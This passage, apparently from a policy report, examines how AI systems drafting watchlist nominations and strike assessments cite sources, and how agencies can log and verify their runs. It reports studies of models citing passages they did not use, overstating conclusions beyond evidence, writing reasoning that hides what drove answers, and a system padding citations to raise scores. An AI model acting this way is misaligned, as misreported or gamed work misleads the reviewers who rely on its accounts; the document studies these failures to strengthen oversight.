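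Models are also unreliable when they write references themselves. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models with web search got 92.7 percent of the reference details right for well-known papers, but only 65 percent for papers newer than their training data. An intelligence report is more like the newer papers, since it probably wasn't in the model's training data. The model should therefore output only a passage number, and software should copy the originator, identifier and date from the database.

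### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers commonly use two measures from the benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). In their plainest form they are:

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim, wholly or partly / all citations

Here is an invented nomination with 10 claims and 12 citations:

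| Claim | Citations | Supporting | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He was born in March 1988 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2. He traveled to the region in May | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3. He stayed for 19 days | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4. He met a recruiter there | 2 | 1 | Yes; the other citation concerns a man of the same name |
| 5. He used two phones there | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6. He shared the group's videos | 1 | 1 | Yes |
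| 7. He returned in June | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 8. He joined the group | 1 | 0 | No; the report says only that the group tried to recruit him |
| 9. He trained with explosives | 0 | 0 | No; there is no citation |
| 10. He sent $4,000 to the recruiter's brother | 2 | 1 | No; a bank record shows the payment, but nothing shows who the recipient is |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 7 of 10 |

Citation recall is 70 percent (7/10) and citation precision is 75 percent (9/12). Both figures depend on how strict the grader is. Human graders for the 2023 benchmark gave a citation credit only if its claim was fully supported. Under that rule, the bank record would get no credit and precision would fall to about 67 percent (8/12).

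*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out other weaknesses. Some statements need no citation, so counting them makes recall look worse than it is. The original rule for precision may also penalize useful extra citations. For instance, it would treat an airline booking as irrelevant because the booking doesn't prove that the man traveled and adds nothing to the border record, even though a reviewer would find it useful.

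Both measures weight every claim equally, which is a more serious problem for a nomination. The three unsupported claims here, that the man joined the group, trained with explosives and paid a recruiter's relative, are the most damaging on the page. A supervisor who saw only "70 percent" might assume that the unsupported claims were minor.

Developers can also raise the scores without improving the evidence. Attaching every source to every claim raises recall but lowers precision. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an automated fact-checking system with a final pass that repairs the format of citations and adds some source names so that the scoring program will count them. The paper states that this pass doesn't check whether the cited evidence supports the sentence. This is harmless in a competition where everyone knows the rules, but an agency that buys software based on such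 a score could be badly misled. For a decision about a person or a target, someone has to check the claims one by one and record each result.

### How accurate current systems' citations are

Much of the recent evidence comes from *research agents*, systems that run many searches on their own and write a long report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. A second language model judged topic and support, and the researchers calibrated its judgments of support by hand.

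Among the leading commercial models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of the linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported the stated facts for only 39 to 77 percent of citations, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually be reassured, often when the page does not support the statement.

Letting the agent search more made this worse. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models get overloaded. Or longer searches may lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, an agency shouldn't assume that a draft based on 300 documents has better citations than one based on 10.

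Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. The tests used different questions, models and graders, so an agency can't predict from these figures how a system will do on classified cables and has to measure that on its own documents.

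#### Claims that go further than their sources

A claim can have some support and still be too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They collected the main conclusions from reports by seven systems on four sets of questions. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary findings. A model then rated the conclusion from 1 (a fair summary of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

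| System | Conclusions rated 3 or worse, across the four sets |
|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 | 23 to 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 to 54% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85 to 93% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high. A person who rated a sample agreed with only 62 percent of the model's ratings of 3 or worse. Two human raters gave the same score only 58 percent of the time, though their scores were almost always within a point of each other. Even so, the problem is clearly common in recent systems. In a nomination, such an error would turn "the group tried to recruit him" into "he joined the group".

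One cause is that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna worked almost entirely from search extracts, typically of fewer than 600 characters. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions rated 3 or worse fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. An agency can easily make both changes, and it should record whether the model received a whole document or only an extract.

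#### Where in the system the errors begin

A research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

They then compared what each part of a system wrote with what it had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if the input didn't support it or if a necessary citation was missing. For AI-Q, the results were:

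| Part of the system | Output | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% |
| Searcher | Summaries of all the pages from one search | 62.0% |
| Researcher | Notes with citations | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator | The final report | 30.9% |

Copying information was much less error-prone than combining it. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. But their method works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it may miss earlier mistakes behind the same sentence. About three in ten of the final errors were statements the input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Automated labels matched human annotators' labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences, which is good enough for finding weak parts but not for judging a single claim.

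MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes instead of the source documents. Such a citation would lead a reviewer to more AI-written text, which the system might have since deleted. Software can prevent this by rejecting any citation that doesn't point to a document in the agency's collection.

### When a citation is correct but unfaithful

A citation that supports a claim may not show where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *faithful* only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from its training data and then cite any passage that agrees. They call this *post-rationalization*.

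In the nomination, the model might base its claim about the May trip on an informant's report but cite the border record, because the record's wording is closer to the claim. Both sources support the claim, so a reader sees nothing wrong. If the agency later learns that the informant made things up and searches for every claim that cites him, it will miss this one and any others the model took from his report but credited to another source.

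When time is short, checking whether the cited source supports the statement should come before checking whether the model actually used that source. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the man traveled can read the border record. If the analyst opened that record before signing the nomination, the human decision did rest on it, however the model produced the statement. But analysts don't open every source, and when they don't, a citation to a source the model didn't use makes the decision record misstate what the decision was based on.

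### Testing whether the model used a passage

The simplest test of faithfulness is to remove the cited passage and run the model again with everything else unchanged. If the claim disappears, the model probably depended on the passage. If the claim remains, the citation may be unfaithful, or another passage may contain the same fact. The tester should then remove every passage that supports the claim. If the claim still appears, it probably comes from training data or is a guess. A model can give different answers to identical input, so the tester should also run it several times with nothing removed to see how often the claim is missing by chance.

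Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model that reads news articles and estimates the probability of an event. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them, the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460, or 23 percent, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary runs. The article apparently affected the forecast in these cases, but the explanation did not reveal it. Each version was run three times, so some of the shifts may be due to chance.

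In another test, one false article was inserted into each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81 percent of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5 percent. The citations were mostly faithful to what the model had relied on, but the false evidence made the forecasts wrong. Faithful citations show a reviewer what to check, but they don't stop a planted report from misleading the model.

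Another test alters a passage instead of removing it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model five passages per question and had it answer with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, left the original source in place, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

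This happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

The most useful part of the newer work is a control, a matching run without the planted words. In one variant, the raw results suggested that models followed the planted words 79 to 90 percent of the time, but the control showed that the models were already citing those passages for other sentences, so the planted words explained none of that rate. Wallat and colleagues had reported that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, but they used a much larger model and no such control, so that figure is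 best treated as an early warning. The newer figures have a limit too, since a citation that moves when someone plants four words is fragile but may have been faithful before the change.

Research on a model's internal workings suggests why citations change so easily. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran a small Llama model on the same question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and it was partly separate from the process that produced the answer. If larger models work similarly, they would be prone to mistakenly citing a record about another man with the same name.

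An agency can't run these tests on every sentence, but it could test the claims that a decision needs in order to meet the standard, plus a random sample of the others. It can run the tests later only if it has stored the passages, prompt and settings.

### Citing while writing, citing afterward and quoting first

A model can add citations as it writes, or a program can find sources for a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the same small Llama model for nearly all the methods. "Coverage" below is the share of the right sources that appear in the answer. "Correctness" combines precision with the share of the right sources cited. The figures show the most advanced method of each kind on a question-answering dataset, and the best reported results on a fact-checking dataset.

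| Dataset | Citing while writing | Citing afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (ALCE) | 37% coverage, 21% correctness | 75% coverage, 42% correctness |
| Checking single claims (FEVER) | 27% coverage, 94% correctness | 74% coverage, 75% correctness |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes work, and during writing where precision matters most. They also found that giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than when the citations were added.

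Their recommendation makes sense for a reader who wants to check facts, but much less for a reviewer who wants to know what an assessment was based on. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation added to a finished text by a separate search is unfaithful by design, because that search played no part in writing the text. Such a citation can also hide an invented claim. If the model made up the trip in May and a later search found a border record for a man of the same name, the trip would appear to be documented.

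Quoting first avoids much of this. The model, or a search program, selects exact quotations, and the model then writes only from them. Software can check that each quotation matches the stored document character for character, and a reviewer can compare one sentence with one quotation in seconds. The closest evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with extracts copied from the sources. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent, with no real change in report quality. The recall gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, so it could be partly chance.

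A quotation can still mislead if the text that follows it casts doubt on it. The quotation "He joined the group" might come from a sentence that continues "according to a rival who has since withdrawn the accusation". The model should therefore also receive the surrounding text, or the whole document if it fits.

For nominations and target folders, a sensible procedure is to quote the sources first, have the model cite those quotations as it writes, and then run a separate check that flags unsupported claims. Repairing the draft at that last stage can lose relevant sources. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, three ways of repairing a finished draft made its claims better supported, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from about 39 percent to between 27 and 30 percent. If the check adds a source, the record should label the citation "added afterward" so that nobody mistakes it for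 the origin of the claim.

### What the model absorbed in training

Retrieval can't trace a statement that came from training, because the model doesn't keep its training documents as files it could look up. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each piece of text, and a statement may depend on thousands of documents or none in particular. *Training-data attribution* is the attempt to work out which documents influenced an output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this a "fundamental open problem". Their method adjusts a model toward and away from a piece of generated text, then measures which training documents the model predicts better or worse as a result.

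A simpler approach is to search for matching words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer with all of its training data, about 3.2 billion documents, and shows exact matches within about five seconds. It works only for someone who has the complete training data, which companies often keep secret. The researchers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output and should not be read as a citation supporting it. A common phrase may match a document that had nothing to do with the answer.

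Exact matching also becomes less reliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables, in which OLMoTrace was far worse than another method at ranking the true source of longer excerpts. Ordinary paraphrase would probably cause the same problem in prose.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested methods for tracing a model's answers to the training documents behind them. They had models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine small models on them, and asked questions about their contents. Since the facts existed nowhere else, each correct answer had a known source. They also added decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed for the answer. Their best method put a true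 source among its top ten candidates 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for the best ordinary search.

That is real progress, but it was made under favorable conditions, with small models and a known list of a few thousand articles and their variants. Even then, the true source was missing from the top ten almost half the time. An agency using a commercial model would have to search billions of documents it doesn't hold. For now, training-data attribution can suggest where to look for a source, but it can't supply the citation for a nomination or a strike.

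### A rule for claims with no retrievable source

A claim should not count toward putting a person on a watchlist or attacking a target unless a reviewer with the right access can retrieve a passage that supports it. A sensitive source can meet this test if the agency that owns it has committed to keeping it and producing it on request. When a model writes a claim without such a passage, the analyst should:

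1. Search the agency's documents again for support.
2. If a passage supports the claim, read it, cite it and label the citation "added afterward".
3. If a passage supports only a weaker claim, rewrite the claim to match.
4. If there is no support, remove the claim from the assessment and keep it in the decision record as a lead, with a note of where the search looked.
5. Decide again whether the remaining claims meet the standard.

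Common knowledge, such as which country a city is in, needs no citation unless somebody disputes it. An analyst's own inference won't appear in any document, so the analyst should label it as an inference and list the claims it depends on.

The rule should also be weaker for claims that weigh against an attack or a listing. If a model writes that a building is now a school and nobody can find the source, the model may have learned it from a website during training. The claim isn't proof, but planners should check the building again before they approve a strike, as they should after finding a mismatch with a public map.

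In the invented nomination, claim 8 becomes "the group tried to recruit him". Claim 9, the explosives training, comes out. Claim 10 becomes "he sent $4,000 to a man whose connection to the recruiter is unknown". Claim 9 remains as a lead, so an analyst can still look for evidence of the training. This matters because an official might object that the training could be real and that removing it might keep a dangerous man off the list. Meanwhile, the official has to decide whether the nine supported claims, about a man who traveled, met a recruiter and shared videos, are enough to list him.

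## Logging the model's run and keeping the log intact

An agency can check a model's quotation, or rerun the model without a certain passage, only if it has kept what the model received. The *run log* records the inputs, settings, searches, tool calls and outputs from one use of an AI system. Software can write nearly all of it while the system runs. If nobody sets this up in advance, the agency usually can't reconstruct the log later, because staff add documents to the index, companies replace their models, and a list of search results may vanish when an analyst closes a window.

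### The fields and what they are for

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run number, times with time zone, user and purpose | Who used the system, when, and for which decision? |
| Model, exact version and host | Which model wrote this, and on whose computers? |
| Standing instructions and the analyst's prompt, word for word | What did people ask for, and did they suggest an answer? |
| Settings, including those that control randomness | Under what conditions could someone repeat the run? |
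| Index version | Which documents could the search have found that day? |
| Searches, in the system's own words | What did the system look for? |
| Ranked results, including unused ones | What did the search find that the model never received? |
| Passages given to the model | What did the model have to work from? |
| Tool calls and what each returned | What else did the system look up or calculate? |
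| Reasoning text, if the model exposes it | Did the model mention a document or a doubt that the output leaves out? |
| Output, before anyone edited it | What did the model itself write? |
| Edits, each with a name and time | Which words come from a person? |

In the example of the building with a playground, a reviewer might find that the recent photograph ranked 31st in the search results but the system passed only the top ten to the model. If the photograph isn't in the results, the reviewer can use the index version to tell whether the search missed it or the collection lacked it. Engineers would fix these problems in different ways.

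The log should also cover every run, including those whose output nobody used. An analyst could ask a model five times whether a man belongs to a group, get "unclear" four times and "yes" once, and keep the "yes". If the log included only that run, the answer would look much firmer than it was. Logging should therefore start when the analyst submits a prompt, not when the analyst accepts an output.

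A model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud companies may put a new version behind the same name without telling customers. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can log a hash of the model's file. An agency that uses a commercial service can't do this, so its contract should require a version identifier that the company never reuses. The log should also record the host, because the same open model can perform differently at different companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) links this partly to differences in the fixed text that each company wraps around a prompt and in how much it compresses the model's numbers to save memory.

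### A sample entry

Different agencies and suppliers can read one another's logs more easily if they use a common vocabulary. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides one. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a sentence. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for an activity. Here is an invented entry for the claim about the man's trip in May:

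| PROV term | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Entity | P: border-crossing record 4471, version 2, page 1, with its hash |
| Entity | C: "He traveled to the region in May" |
| Activity | R: run 5506, March 4, 2026, 09:12:40 to 09:13:05 UTC, with a link to its full log |
| Agent | A: analyst 17 |
| used | R → P |
| wasGeneratedBy | C → R |
| wasAssociatedWith | R → A |
| wasDerivedFrom | C → P, according to the model's own citation |

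The last four rows link the first four. A reviewer can start from the claim and follow the links back to the border record, or start from the record and list every run that used it. If the analyst later rewrites the claim, the edit becomes a new activity that produces a new entity, and the old wording stays in the log.

The "used" row is more reliable than the "wasDerivedFrom" row. The "used" row records a fact, because the software itself gave the passage to the model. The "wasDerivedFrom" row depends on a citation that may be unfaithful, so it should be marked as untested until someone has checked the citation.

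### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Running the model again with the stored prompt and settings may not reproduce the original answer, because the documents or the model may have changed. Even if neither has, the answer may vary between runs.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. The *seed* setting fixes the sequence of random choices. A temperature of zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee the same text every time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large study in which outputs still differed under those settings.

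Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still slightly change the result.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab for why the order in which numbers are added would change between two identical requests. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The text about one man can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

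The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output builds on that choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports a test with thousands of answers from OpenAI's models under fixed seeds, in which the outputs diverged at only a small number of positions. Even one such position could matter in a nomination if the choice there is between "traveled" and "may have traveled".

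Two runs are more likely to diverge when the output is longer. To illustrate with an invented rate, if each token had a 1 in 2,000 chance of diverging, two runs of a 1,000-token summary would differ about 39 percent of the time, and two runs of a 10,000-token text would differ more than 99 percent of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites a finding that consistency falls as outputs get longer, which would make models that write long reasoning especially variable. The differences can affect correctness as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites tests in which accuracy on the same questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

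Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the system. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B. Throughput fell by about 61.5 percent in the baseline version. Another project, LLM-42, checks outputs and redoes them where necessary, but only for requests that need to be repeatable, so the overhead depends on how many of those there are. An agency could reasonably accept this overhead when a model drafts nominations or target folders.

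An agency that plans to rerun the model would still have to store the original output. An exact rerun years later needs the same model, software and documents, and probably the same kind of hardware, and the company that supplied the model may have retired it by then. Without the original output, nobody could tell whether the rerun had reproduced it.

Reruns are still useful for measuring how stable a claim was. If a reviewer runs the stored inputs 20 times and the trip in May appears in only 11 drafts, the model's support for that claim was weak, even though the draft the analyst saw stated it without qualification.

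### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for treating this text as an account of why the model gave its answer. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything from the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must use it, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer. If the third condition fails, the model may have based its answer directly on the prompt and written reasoning that merely fits.

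In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the second condition on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. In those cases, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

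The rate was only 53.9 percent for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. A prompt such as "summarize the evidence that this man is a courier" contains such a hint. The reasoning may well omit the hint's influence, but anyone who reads the stored prompt can see the hint. Young also cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The model would probably treat an analyst's suggestion as helpful.

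Where the model exposes its reasoning, the log should store it separately from the answer. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but 28.6 percent of answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and contain little about how the model reached them. The percentages are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

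Even if a model's reasoning mentions every influence on its answer, it may not show which ones mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small models after each step of a math solution, let them continue 50 times from there, and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one solution, two steps in which the model checked its own work looked equally important. The first did not change the chance of reaching the original answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.

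Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the limit set by the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but not on correct ones. Steps that cite documents in an intelligence assessment may be easier to judge than steps in a math problem. Still, a reviewer who reads a chain of thought and picks out the decisive report is probably guessing.

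The model's reasoning text can be informative even when it isn't faithful, as some researchers Young cites argue. It may mention a report or a doubt about a man's identity that the output leaves out. A reviewer should follow up such leads, but shouldn't accept the reasoning as evidence for a claim or as proof of what the model relied on. Rerunning the model without a passage is a better test of whether it relied on that passage.

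### Hash chains and Merkle trees

After a mistaken strike, somebody may want the log to read differently. Storing a hash beside each record doesn't prevent this, because a person who can change the record can usually replace the hash too. A *hash chain* makes it harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte value. The software hashes an agreed starting value, h(0), together with the first record to get h(1), then hashes h(1) with the second record to get h(2), and so on. If someone changes record 500 in a chain of 1,000, h(500) and every later hash will change. A reviewer with a trusted copy of h(1,000) can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. Deleting, inserting or reordering records has the same effect.

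An administrator who controls the whole log could change record 500 and recompute every hash after it. The agency should therefore send the latest hash to an outside office, such as its inspector general, at short intervals. If it does so every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of records unnoticed. The outside office doesn't need access to the records, and the hash reveals practically nothing about them.

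A chain is awkward when a reviewer is allowed to see only one record. To confirm that the record belongs to the chain, the reviewer has to recompute every later hash up to the next trusted one. That requires all the records in between, many of which may be secret or concern other people. A *Merkle tree* avoids this problem. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left. The outside office holds the root.

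With eight records, the agency can prove that record 3 is in the tree by supplying the record and three hashes:

1. The reviewer hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4.
2. The reviewer combines that result with the hash for records 1 and 2.
3. The reviewer combines that result with the hash for records 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root.

Each step doubles the number of records covered, so checking one record in a tree of n takes about log₂ n hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the reviewer sees none of the other 999,999 records. This would suit a judge who is allowed to see only one person's file.

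A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the agency logged it, but not that the record was true. If the border record was already about another man of the same name when the system stored it, the hash will still match.

Hashes also can't reveal a run that nobody logged. An analyst may use a different tool, or an engineer may switch logging off for ten minutes. The best available check is to compare the log with a separate count, such as the one on the model's server or the supplier's bill. If the server handled 1,214 requests on a day when the log gained 1,200 entries, 14 runs are missing. This check fails if the analyst used a system that the agency doesn't know about.

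### How long to keep the log

ICD 206 sets a low minimum for keeping source records. When an analyst cites a source that changes, disappears or isn't in systematic storage, ODNI requires the agency to keep a record of it for at least one year. The directive's examples include the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but it would also fit a session with a language model. If a product's judgments are valid for a stated period, the agency must keep such records for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. An estimate that looks ten years ahead could outlast its source records by five years. The agency must also keep the finished product, with its endnotes, as a document of record, so a citation may remain long after the source is gone.

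Errors often take longer than a year to surface:

| Case | Delay |
|---|---|
| Kabul strike of 2021 | 19 days until the military acknowledged the mistake |
| A watchlist redress case | Open for 1,504 days, or more than four years |
| The watchlisting of Rahinah Ibrahim | Almost nine years until an agent's error came to light |
| Footage of the Hawija strike of 2015 | Nine years and nine months until the ministry found it |
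| School in Minab | 10 to 13 years between the change of use and the strike |

A one-year limit would have covered only the Kabul strike. These cases are not a random sample, and they probably understate the typical delay, because the table can't include errors that nobody has discovered yet. Some of those errors may never be found because the agency has already deleted the evidence.

The retention period should start when a decision stops having effects, not when the software writes the log. If a person stays on the watchlist for eight years and the agency deletes the log after five, nobody can properly check the entry during the last three. A defensible rule would keep the log for a watchlist entry for as long as the entry exists and ten years afterward, and the log for a strike for at least 15 years. An open complaint, lawsuit or investigation should suspend deletion. If a run contributed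 to no decision, the agency could delete its log sooner, perhaps after two years. The exact periods are a matter of judgment, but each should be longer than the delays that have already occurred in similar cases.

### The missing footage from Hawija

A long retention period doesn't help if nobody can find the file. On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, and at least 70 civilians died. The next morning, another Dutch F-16 filmed the damage from a distance.

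An independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager began investigating the strike in November 2020 and repeatedly asked for this footage. In November 2022 the defense ministry answered that the footage did not exist, since it had shown nothing new and other data had overwritten it the next day. The commission published its report in January 2025. Two months later, a newspaper's questions prompted another search, and the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) told parliament that staff had found the footage on a system at Leeuwarden air base.

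A second commission then reconstructed what had happened. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) concludes that the footage had been in the archives at two air bases, Leeuwarden and Volkel, throughout the first inquiry. It describes a series of small failures:

- The unit's rules covered footage of attacks but not of later flights. Someone sensibly filed the clip, which lasts 4 minutes and 25 seconds, with the attack of June 2, so a search of the archive for June 3 found nothing. The Sorgdrager commission itself asked at one point for footage from June 4.
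- People used different names for the footage. When the Sorgdrager commission asked the ministry's central archive for it, the archive pointed to a six-second excerpt.
- In 2022 an official asked Leeuwarden for material on the later flight. He already had the attack footage, so the request excluded "weapon system video", and staff apparently skipped the whole video folder.
- The same official then concluded that the footage no longer existed. He had never come across it, and he knew as an F-16 pilot that crews reuse the recorders. The Sorgdrager commission received this inference as a fact.
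- In early 2023 an employee who was compiling a list of strikes saw the footage but did not know that anyone was looking for it.

In 2015 the unit edited 26 seconds of the missing footage into a video of 2 minutes and 17 seconds. The ministry showed this video to several defense ministers and gave it to prosecutors and the Sorgdrager commission, but nobody recognized the 26 seconds. The commission received the video in June 2021, more than seven weeks before it first asked for the missing footage in writing. If the editing software had stored a "wasDerivedFrom" link for each segment, the link for those 26 seconds would have pointed directly to the original file.

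The editing program's logs still showed, ten years later, which accounts had made the clips. But nobody could establish who opened the folder at Volkel on March 9, 2023, because the only trace was a small file with a date and no name. The recorded times also conflict. Commissie Brouwer's report says that the unit saved six clips of the attack between 11:31 and 12:31, but a table in the same report puts this between 13:31 and 14:28. A difference in time zones may explain most of the gap, so the log should record the zone with every time.

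The two commissions disagree about what the ministry knew. In a letter to the minister, the Sorgdrager commission (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) objected that the ministry had withheld a crucial source, though it couldn't yet tell whether this was deliberate. It noted that several members of the military had reported seeing the footage soon after the flight, some of them in The Hague. Commissie Brouwer found no sign of deliberate withholding and concluded that the original footage could not have been available in The Hague at that time. Its reconstruction is detailed and probably right, but a complete log of who opened and copied the file in June 2015 would be better evidence than memories or a reconstruction.

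The inquiries also differ on how much the footage matters. It shows the industrial area "completely wiped out", in Just Security's translation, and part of a neighboring residential area destroyed. The Sorgdrager commission concluded that the unit's commander should have reported suspected civilian casualties, and that prosecutors would then have opened an investigation at once. Commissie Brouwer considered the footage of limited military value because an American drone had taken better images the same morning. A third inquiry, summarized in the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), found that the images gave the commander no reason to complete his report differently. Because the footage had been retrieved, all three inquiries could judge the same images, even though they disagreed about what it meant.

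Most of the remedies take little effort. The clip would have been easier to find if it had a permanent identifier and a recording date stored separately from the folder's date. Anyone who says a file doesn't exist should have to list the systems they searched, the search terms they used and the date of the search, and to label any conclusion that rests on inference. If the official had done this in 2022, the commission could have seen that nobody had searched the video folder at Leeuwarden.

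Inquiries also need to keep their source records intact. Commissie Brouwer reports that the archive the Sorgdrager commission handed over was missing some of the sources behind that commission's later findings.

### The case for deleting

Cost is a weak reason to delete text. If an agency logs 1,200 records a day at 1 megabyte each, it needs 1.2 gigabytes a day, or about 440 gigabytes a year. Fifteen years comes to about 6.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, though the agency would want several copies. A megabyte holds roughly 160,000 words of plain text, so many runs will each fit in one, but a run in which an agent opens hundreds of long documents will not. The system can save space by storing each document version once and pointing to it from every run that used it.

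Video takes up much more space than text. At 5 megabits a second, six drones watching a compound for eight hours would produce about 108 gigabytes, a quarter of the yearly total for text. An agency could afford to keep this much video for strikes, but keeping all its surveillance video for 15 years would require far more storage.

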